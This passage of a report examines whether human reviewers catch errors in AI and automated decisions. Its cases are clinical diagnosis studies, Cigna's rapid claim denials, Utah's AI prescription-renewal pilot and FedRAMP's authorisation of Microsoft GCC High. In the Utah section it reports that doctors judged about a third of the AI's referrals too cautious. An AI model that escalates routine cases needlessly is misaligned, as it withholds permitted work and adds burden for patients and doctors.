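| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product was fictitious, and 30 percent of its last 40 suggestions were wrong, so these figures can't be taken as error rates for a real clinic. They do show that a specialist with years of practice can miss an error they would probably have avoided when working alone.

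In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations of the AI's answers did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

Citations can even make the problem worse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries with an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The researchers planted no errors, so any mistakes were the system's own. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

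Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 decisions, however, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not randomise which answers came with convincing sources, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, checking the sources, as a conscientious reviewer would, seems to have led many doctors to abandon correct answers.

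### When the AI is right more often than its reviewer

The usual argument for having a professional review AI outputs assumes that the professional knows better than the AI. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published can be used to test this assumption, because how often the AI was right by itself can be inferred from them. The table shows the outcomes of all 736 decisions.

| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
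|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The AI was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5 percent, while the doctors were right in 82.6 percent after seeing its answers. The doctors corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors, about a third, but they also gave a wrong answer 67 times when the AI had shown them the right one. The AI in this test ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. On a larger set of dermatology questions, the same citation system running on GPT-5 got 93 percent right, and newer models are stronger still.

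A similar result had surprised researchers in 2024, when Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. One explanation was that the doctors lacked practice with chatbots, in which case training and better software should have narrowed the gap.

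Later trials give that explanation some support. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians who used AI did better than those with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

The gap can also persist in a trial that counts as a success. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. Of the 5,264 readings with AI, 4,327 were correct before and after the pathologist saw the AI's prediction, and 477 changed from wrong to correct, so about 91 percent ended correct. The AI's displayed prediction was correct in about 98 percent of readings and wrong in only 120. In at least 340 readings, therefore, the pathologist's final diagnosis was wrong even though the AI's prediction was correct.

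A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result by recognising which of its answers are wrong. In 219 decisions in the dermatology study, either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of these and the doctor in 48. The doctors' final answers were right in 141. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they would have done better by always following the AI.

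The evidence does not justify removing the reviewer from hospitals. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies used written cases or structured tasks. In a written case, someone has already collected the relevant facts, whereas a real patient may forget to mention a drug or look much sicker than the record suggests. Average accuracy also ignores how serious each error is. A reviewer who adds a few harmless errors but stops one fatal dose may be worth having. The evidence does undermine the assumption that a human signature always makes an output more accurate, regardless of who signs or how strong the model is.

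### Designs in which review helped

One way to protect the reviewer's judgment is to have the doctor answer before seeing the AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues did this, and 37 of their 46 doctors became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, while one became less accurate. But they had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so their results don't show how much the order contributed. Everett and colleagues tried both orders and found that the AI improved diagnosis either way. Doctors who answer first must also give every case their full attention, which removes much of the time saving that made AI attractive.

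Google tested a different division of labour in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Its system interviewed patients by text but could not give them individual medical advice. It drafted a summary, a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor then read the draft, edited it and decided what to send the patient.

The researchers used actors to play patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care doctors did the interviews under the same restrictions, also with a doctor supervising. The AI took better histories and wrote better drafts than either group, and the final decisions in its cases were better. Supervising the AI also took less time than an ordinary consultation had in earlier work.

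The arrangement gives the reviewer time and a complete record of the interview, and nothing happens until the reviewer acts. These are advantages over an alert that interrupts a nurse. But the clinicians in the comparison groups were working in an unfamiliar way, which probably made them look worse than they are. The main comparison was also between whole teams, so a good result may be due more to the AI's drafts than to the doctor's corrections.

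Software can also withhold a prediction when the model's confidence is low, leaving the clinician to decide unaided. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but led to more false negatives, in which the clinician misses a condition the patient has. Clinicians may take the missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong. A hospital would have to decide which kind of error is worse, and for a disease like sepsis the missed cases could easily outweigh the gain.

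### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The doctors in these studies had time to think and no reason to prefer one answer. Reviewers at an insurance company may be short of time and have a reason to prefer one answer. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. An algorithm checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor for denial.

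Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees described signing denials in batches without opening patient files, and one of them said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

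PXDX was a matching rule, much simpler than current AI, but a better model would not have fixed the review. The doctors had no patient record in front of them, so they could not form their own view. In the earlier formula, the chance of noticing a wrong denial was close to zero, and the doctors' training and legal authority made no difference.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that ProPublica was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care, which is fair, although patients could still face an unexpected bill. The claim about speeding up payment is harder to accept, because Cigna officials estimated in a 2014 presentation that adding one nerve test to the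 list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. In one case that ProPublica followed, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient, Nick van Terheyden, to have a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency the test was meant to find. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, and across US insurers customers appealed only about 0.2 percent of 49 million denials in 2021, according to PBS. A low appeal rate is therefore very weak evidence that reviewers made few mistakes.

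Cigna's doctors also faced time pressure outside the bulk system. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, reprinted a follow-up report on Cigna's internal dashboards, which listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance. Some of the company's doctors complained that they could not do a good job in that time. Even at four minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, so Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors or deny far fewer claims.

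### Laws that require a professional to decide

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars insurers from letting an algorithm alone deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make the decision and consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

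Such laws would stop an insurer from sending out denials that no doctor has approved, but doctors had already signed Cigna's denials. Many states required medical review before 2023, and California's rules required a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of claims. A former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved the system. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued in California, arguing that decisions averaging 1.2 seconds broke the state's existing rule on investigating claims.

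There is still little public evidence on whether SB 1120 has changed how often insurers deny claims or how often those denials are wrong. The Cigna case gives some reason to doubt that naming the decision-maker is enough. Arizona's wording is better because it describes what the doctor must do, although an inspector would still need a way to check that the doctor did it. Time records would be an easy place to start. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the PXDX cases they had handled, and a regulator could ask any insurer for the same figures. An average of 1.2 seconds per case is good evidence that doctors did not think about the cases, though meeting a minimum time would not prove that they had.

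### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to make individual review temporary. In January 2026 the state waived some of its rules on who may practise medicine so that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions. The AI checks a patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about symptoms and other drugs, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

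The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how doctors review prescription renewals handled by an AI. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah must review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI acts alone and doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and may refer it to one of the company's doctors.

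Public accounts of these terms differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) says doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a considerably stronger safeguard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, which would be a weaker safeguard.

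After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, after which 97 percent of all recommended renewals had approval from at least one doctor. The AI referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of those referrals too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

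The results are encouraging, but reviewers could agree with the AI when it was wrong. They worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they might not learn of a side effect it had failed to ask about. They were also checking an existing recommendation, which is the situation that produces automation bias. The second doctor saw only cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation has begun.

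About three months into the trial, no one had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the state did not yet have strong evidence that patients benefited. The state has since removed one drug from the approved list.

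If doctors found no serious error among 250 patients in the first phase, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. The later sampling would be slow to find rarer problems, and doctors would review those renewals only after the patients had their drugs. Suppose the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000. Ten patients a month would be affected, and if doctors reviewed 5 percent of renewals, they would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the ten.

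The state's own medical experts had little say in the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and strongly recommended immediate suspension. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It offered to work with the board, whose role it described as advisory. The state's AI office can change or cancel the trial, but ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that none of the five people overseeing it was a doctor.

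The department's answer was reasonable for the first phase, which was still under way seven months after launch. It will be much weaker once the AI acts alone, the stage that most worried the board. Relations have since improved. The state has set up a joint working group with the board and asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

Utah has also approved a similar trial with a shorter first stage. Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne, including first prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, check the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and then review a weekly sample. The lower risk of the treatments may justify the smaller first stage. But even if none of the first 100 patients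 had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3 percent. Also, unlike Doctronic's renewals, a first prescription does not follow an earlier decision by a doctor.

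## How FedRAMP reviewers lost an argument they had the evidence for

Utah's medical board objected to the prescription trial only after patients had started using it. Reviewers at FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for assessing cloud services, also had concerns about a product that was already in use, and a much larger one. For most of five years they asked Microsoft how one of its government services protected data, and they never got an answer that satisfied them. FedRAMP authorised the service anyway, largely because so many agencies already depended on it.

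### From one agency's approval to everyone's

The Obama administration created FedRAMP in 2011, when it told agencies to move to the cloud wherever they could find a secure and affordable service. Until then, each agency had vetted services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security rules differently. Under FedRAMP, the government would vet each service once and every agency could reuse the results.

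A cloud service usually gained FedRAMP authorisation in four steps. The provider wrote a system security plan describing the service's controls, then hired a third-party assessor to test them. An agency that wanted the service reviewed the plan and the assessor's report and, if satisfied, authorised the service for its own use, which made the agency the sponsor. Finally, FedRAMP's central office reviewed the whole package and, if it approved, listed the service as authorised on a public website, the Marketplace. Other agencies could then rely on the same package.

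Agencies could use a service while it was still under central review. The Marketplace also listed these services as "in process", which advertised them to every other agency for free.

The checks by the assessor and the sponsor were uneven, although in theory they had applied the same requirements and left the central office little to do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined packages at four agencies and made 22 recommendations to them. According to ProPublica, GAO found that some agency reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had authorised many packages with details missing. FedRAMP then began to look harder at new packages, according to a former reviewer, and Microsoft's was one of the first to arrive.

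### Microsoft's missing diagrams

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of Microsoft cloud services, including email and the meeting software Teams, for sensitive government data. ProPublica published its investigation of FedRAMP's review of it in March 2026. The reporters had internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some spoke anonymously and were defending their own work, but documents support the main findings.

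The Justice Department sponsored GCC High. Its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, approved the product in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP in April.

The reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show the route data takes between servers and where software encrypts and decrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that someone who intercepts a message can't read it. A longer route has more places where encryption can fail. In an invented example where each transfer between servers independently has a 98 percent chance of correct encryption, the chance that every transfer is encrypted correctly is about 90 percent for 5 transfers and 67 percent for 20. Microsoft had built its cloud partly on decades-old code, and one reviewer compared the result to a "pile of spaghetti pies".

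Microsoft said that diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later the company sent a white paper on its encryption strategy, but it didn't show where on the route encryption started and stopped. FedRAMP supplied a template with the level of detail it wanted. Microsoft's diagrams still lacked that detail, and the reviewers never moved on to other services. Former members of the team say that Amazon and Google routinely provided it.

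The assessors Microsoft paid also had doubts. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, both told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. They said so privately, through a channel FedRAMP had encouraged for criticism that assessors did not want to put in their reports. The channel helped the reviewers notice problems but made it harder to act on them. Microsoft could quote Kratos's official recommendation to anyone, and FedRAMP could hardly respond by quoting doubts shared in confidence.

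Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review in October 2023, a few months after Chinese hackers had broken into a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud. He wrote to Microsoft that staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, and that the company would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation. Over the three and a half years of the review, that averages only about 11 hours a month.

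Microsoft looked for allies, and at a meeting that December its representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should accept the work the assessor and the Justice Department had already done. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, supported Bergin and criticised FedRAMP, according to two people who were there. Without FedRAMP's approval, Rogers would have been the official responsible if hackers had got in. Pentagon officials were also asking about the delay, because defence contractors had bought GCC High and worried that using it broke their contracts.

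FedRAMP's new permanent director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and tried to examine other evidence. The team finished examining only Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". In the same summary, the team wrote, "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." It concluded that a conditional authorisation was more valuable than a refusal.

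FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024. In an attached report, it listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and told agencies to take their questions to Microsoft.

### What Microsoft, Kratos and the GSA say

Microsoft stands by the product. It says it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where it could and never received the 2024 team's criticisms. Bergin called the requests for diagrams a "rock fetching exercise" and said Microsoft's drawings always lacked something because there was no standard for how to draw them.

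That complaint has some merit, since a reviewer who can always ask for more detail can keep any product waiting indefinitely. Kratos also says that Microsoft submitted every diagram needed to meet FedRAMP's defined requirements. Both sides could be partly right if the rules called for a diagram without specifying how detailed it had to be. However, FedRAMP did send a template, and Microsoft's competitors reportedly managed to provide the diagrams. The best answer to Bergin is that the 2024 team stopped asking for diagrams and still came to a similar conclusion. But both teams established only that they could not confirm the encryption was sound, not that it was faulty.

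Kratos stands by its assessment and "absolutely refutes" the suggestion that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It regards its talks with FedRAMP as normal cooperation. FedRAMP thought the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder. It placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

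Bergin also argued that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should either accept their answers or take up the problem with them. FedRAMP did take up the problem with Kratos. If FedRAMP had to accept whatever an assessor reported, a firm paid by the provider would effectively be making the government's decision.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It denies that the scheme creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and says that an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says this was unrelated to the decisions on GCC High.

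### The rising price of a refusal

Under the formula from the first section, encryption in transit was in scope and the reviewers noticed within months that they could not verify it, but the review failed at the last step, when someone had to act on the problem.

FedRAMP had the formal power to refuse throughout, but that power became harder to use every year. In 2020 it could have rejected the package as incomplete, which would mainly have upset Microsoft and the Justice Department, but it kept asking questions. By 2023 other agencies and the defence industry were using the product, and Conrad's refusal did not get them to stop. By late 2024 the second team could see what a refusal would disrupt, while the harm from an unverified encryption route was still hypothetical.

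The conditions resemble those JPMorgan's validators attached to the bank's faulty value-at-risk model. In both cases the reviewers had found a good reason to withhold approval but accepted a promise instead. Microsoft says it has kept its promise and has since met FedRAMP's performance requirements. But the conditions could do little about services in the package that neither team had examined.

### Engineers whom the security plan left out

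FedRAMP's reviewers concentrated on encryption and missed Microsoft's use of foreign engineers, which was arguably easier to understand. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that such engineers, some of them in China, had helped maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for a decade. US staff with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervised them but often lacked the technical skill to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft used similar arrangements for other departments' clouds, including GCC High.

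The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. The Justice Department bars non-citizens from helping to maintain its systems unless it grants a waiver. A Justice Department employee said officials there learned of the practice from the press.

Reviewers would not have learned from Microsoft's written plans who could get access to its systems. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company gave the Defense Department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explains that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel" when they need access. It doesn't mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing firm. The Pentagon's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department,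 called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

Microsoft says it disclosed the escort arrangement and monitored the sessions closely. It acknowledges that the written plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew where the unscreened staff might be. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica they use no staff in China for federal customers, and Google said its staff meet the government's location and citizenship requirements.

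This time the government failed to notice. Its reviewers read the vendor's own description, which used the term "non-screened personnel". The term was accurate but gave them no reason to think of China. Someone who had run a large cloud service would know that it needs engineers around the clock, and might have asked where they worked. A checklist could have caught the problem just as well with one question asking which countries the support staff worked in.

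### An indictment for misleading assessors

A misleading description is even harder to catch if the provider also misleads the people who check it. US prosecutors accuse a former manager at a Virginia contractor of doing this. A grand jury indicted the manager in December 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies the contractor as Accenture Federal Services.

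Prosecutors allege that from March 2020 until at least November 2021 the manager falsely claimed that a cloud platform met FedRAMP's High requirements, despite repeated warnings that it lacked necessary access controls, logging and monitoring. The manager allegedly hid these deficiencies from the third-party assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. The manager has pleaded not guilty to charges of wire fraud, major government fraud and obstruction of a federal audit. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government itself.

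If the allegations are true, people inside the company had noticed the problem, but what the official assessors saw was staged. The threat of prison may deter others, but prosecution is slow; the indictment came four years after the alleged conduct ended.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP had problems besides Microsoft. FedRAMP (2025) describes the programme as "in crisis" in late 2024, when final reviews took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. It had authorised only just over 350 services in 13 years. Nearly 90 more were waiting, and it had planned to complete 50 that year. Providers also had to wait for permission to make significant changes to authorised services. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, put that wait at 4 to 12 months, long enough to leave agencies with outdated software.

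In December 2024, the month it authorised GCC High, FedRAMP made clearing the backlog its top priority. Its board let reviewers focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. In the year to September 2025, FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations and cleared the backlog. Meanwhile, a small team designed FedRAMP 20x to replace the whole process.

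The new process relies on Key Security Indicators, short statements of outcomes a provider must achieve. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to persistently review whether its security training works, including training for high-risk roles, software developers and incident responders. Each indicator refers to related controls in the long government catalogue on which the older process, Rev5, is based. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counted 63 indicators in 12 themes during the pilot stage. FedRAMP has since removed ten, but it warns providers not to assume that the short list means few rules, because more than 150 other rules also apply.

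A provider can use automated checks, documented processes or both to show that it meets an indicator. Suppose it has 4,000 storage volumes and has forgotten to encrypt 40 of them. Under the old process, its security plan might state that it encrypts all stored data, and an assessor who sampled 25 volumes would probably find nothing wrong. A script that queries every volume would list all 40, and it could run every day. With annual assessments, a fault that appears at a random time exists for six months on average before the next assessment.

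The first pilot tested automated validation in 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions, of which staff managed to review 13, and concludes that automated validation is possible. The pilot was not designed to show whether automated validation catches more failures than human review. That would have required using both methods on the same services, ideally ones with some known faults.

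FedRAMP opened 20x to everyone with its Consolidated Rules for 2026, released in June. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, Classes A to D replace the old impact levels, and Class A is an entry-level certification. Bennet's *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (2026) describes Class B as suited to small-scale services that agencies don't need for essential work, and Class C as covering common services that a whole agency might use. Class D, for the most sensitive uses, is still at the pilot stage. The new rules also require providers to file quarterly reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

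Some of the changes concern what Microsoft and the reviewers had argued about. FedRAMP now expects government-approved encryption only for sensitive data, and no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive. Providers document where they use such encryption, and each agency decides whether that is good enough. In the first pilot, FedRAMP listed diagrams among the "helpful additional items" a provider might include. A record of the provider's security decisions replaces the system security plan. Providers now largely define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

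FedRAMP still uses outside assessors. 360 Advanced (2026) announced that it was the independent assessor for the first full Class C certification. From January 2027, providers must include every indicator in an annual independent assessment, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

### Who decides whether a service is secure

The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP makes sure agencies have the information to judge a cloud service's security for themselves, and that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". The 2024 White House memo had given FedRAMP a broader role. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memo, says "the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to say they're just a paper-pusher" after a security failure.

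It makes sense to leave the final decision to agencies, because the same service might be fine for planning meetings and unsuitable for court records, and only the agency knows how it will use the service. But whether Microsoft encrypts email between two of its servers does not depend on which agency sent it. If 20 agencies each have to find that out, they repeat work that the government created FedRAMP to do once. Many of them won't do it, because they lack the staff.

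FedRAMP is short of staff as well. After cuts by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, it had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica it had become little more than a rubber stamp, while the GSA says oversight is stronger than in 2020. FedRAMP still seems to think it needs experts. In September 2025 it called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk, with nearly ten posts vacant, and it advertised for senior cloud security engineers in its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

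### AI products in the queue

AI companies were among the first to use the new process. Will (2026) reported their status on 3 November in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

| Company | Product | Status under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Enterprise and API Platform | Full Class C certification |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Pilot Class C certification |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Pilot Class B certification |
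| Anthropic | Product not named | Certification under way |

Seven products had full Class A certifications, and nearly 100 had begun the process. These certifications concern the cloud service's security, so an agency that wants to know whether Perplexity's answers are accurate enough for its work has to test that separately.

In December 2025 FedRAMP (2025) announced that three of the AI services it had prioritized were close to approval and that it would act as the assessor itself for the first time. Its staff would also take agency officials through the evidence in person. Under this plan, the assessor of these products would not depend on the provider's money, and agencies would have an expert to question. There was still pressure to approve, because the White House budget office expected the whole government to adopt such tools quickly.

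Agencies may again be coming to depend on products faster than reviewers can check them. Will quotes a FedRAMP blog post saying that products with pilot certifications "have already seen wide-scale usage across government", although FedRAMP lacks the data to demonstrate it. FedRAMP did not label pilot certifications separately on the Marketplace until 21 October 2026. AI companies have also offered agencies large discounts. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares these with the free security upgrade that Microsoft offered government customers after earlier cyberattacks, and warns that there is no such thing as a free lunch. A cheap product can spread through an agency before anyone has finished checking it, and a reviewer who then wants to reject it will be in much the same position as Conrad was.

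### Would 20x have caught the problems with GCC High?

Supporters of 20x can fairly argue that the reviewers lost their power because the process was slow. FedRAMP now aims to decide within 30 days of receiving a package. If it had done so in 2020, it would have ruled on GCC High when refusing was still easy.

FedRAMP also can't review every product for as long as it reviewed GCC High. If two dozen employees each worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing but review, they would have had 300 hours for each of the 144 authorisations in 2025, not counting contractors. The first team spent 480 hours on GCC High and didn't finish reviewing email. FedRAMP hopes to offer agencies thousands of services, and at 1,000 authorisations a year the same staff would have 43 hours for each.

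Automated evidence would probably have helped with some of what the second team found. A machine can easily measure how often a provider scans for vulnerabilities and how long it takes to fix them, and every agency could see the same figures. FedRAMP is also more willing to act on a result that nobody can dispute. It moved to revoke the certifications of ten services that failed its test of whether they answer security emails, but it authorised GCC High despite years of expert doubts.

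The encryption route is a harder case because a script can check only the connections on a list, and the reviewers complained that they had no complete list. They knew what a full answer looked like, so they could tell that Microsoft's was incomplete. A provider that struggles to map its own system might pass every automated check it writes and still miss the connections it has forgotten. A check on who has access could also have missed the engineers in China, since the approved accounts might have belonged to the escorts. A deadline makes the problem worse if reviewers accept an incomplete answer to meet it.

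FedRAMP can keep the speed and still have experts ask such questions if it rejects incomplete packages early and has enough engineers to recognise them. Its critics doubt that it has the staff or the mandate to do this. The record number of authorisations doesn't show whether they are right, because either a better process or a laxer one would produce it.

GCC High may itself eventually become a test case. FedRAMP plans to keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028, but wants providers to move to 20x. GCC High holds such sensitive data that it would presumably need Class D, for which FedRAMP published proposed pilot requirements in October 2026. To make the move, Microsoft would have to submit new evidence, at a time when even more of the government is likely to depend on the product.

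## Whether compliant organisations suffer fewer breaches

FedRAMP authorised GCC High without confirming how Microsoft encrypted its traffic, but one doubtful decision isn't enough to tell whether authorised services are less secure than others. To find out, researchers would have to compare organisations that comply with a standard with similar ones that don't. Few have done so, and much of the evidence people cite is just a list of certified companies that hackers breached.

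South Korea has an unusually complete list of this kind. Its national certificate for security and privacy is called ISMS-P. By December 2025, 27 of the 263 companies that held it, about 10 percent, had suffered a data breach, and none had lost its certificate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*. Breaches at the phone company SK Telecom and the online retailer Coupang had caused particular concern. The government then planned to revoke certificates for serious violations, such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people (The Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*).

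The Korean figures are good evidence that a breach had no effect on a company's certificate, but poor evidence that the certificate was useless, because they leave out uncertified companies. Certification would look useless or even harmful if 5 percent of comparable uncertified companies had breaches, but very effective if 30 percent did.

Certifiers make the same mistake in the other direction. PECB, which sells training and certification, published an article titled *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. If 2 percent of large companies held the certificate and it had no effect on breaches, a list of the 20 largest breaches would still include no certified company about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

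### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Certified and uncertified companies may differ in other ways that affect their breach rates. A careful company may get certified because it already meets most of the standard, which makes the certificate look effective. The certificate can also look harmful if companies with millions of customer records get certified because their clients insist, since these companies attract more hackers.

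Breaches, like misstated accounts, are counted only if someone notices them. For example, if 100 certified companies had 10 breaches and noticed 8, while 100 uncertified companies had 20 and noticed 6, the certified companies would report more breaches despite having half as many. The distortion could be large, since *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is between 3 and 30 times the reported number. It adds that the problem is especially bad among banks and insurers, which get less public scrutiny than shops and internet companies.

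*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) analyses a survey of Canadian businesses in which 18 percent of firms reported at least one security incident in 2021. Certified firms were 1.4 percentage points more likely to report one, after adjustment for size and other characteristics, but chance could easily explain a gap that small. Firms with one or two security employees were 7.4 points more likely to report an incident than firms with none. This gap is hard to interpret because firms may have hired those employees after an attack, or the employees may have found incidents that other firms missed. The statistical support for the gap is also fairly weak, and the gap almost disappears for firms with three or more security employees.

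### Hospitals that bought more security

US hospitals offer better evidence, because HIPAA applied to all of them and there are detailed records of the security technology they used. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them to 938 breaches. They counted up to ten security technologies at each hospital, from antivirus software to iris scanners.

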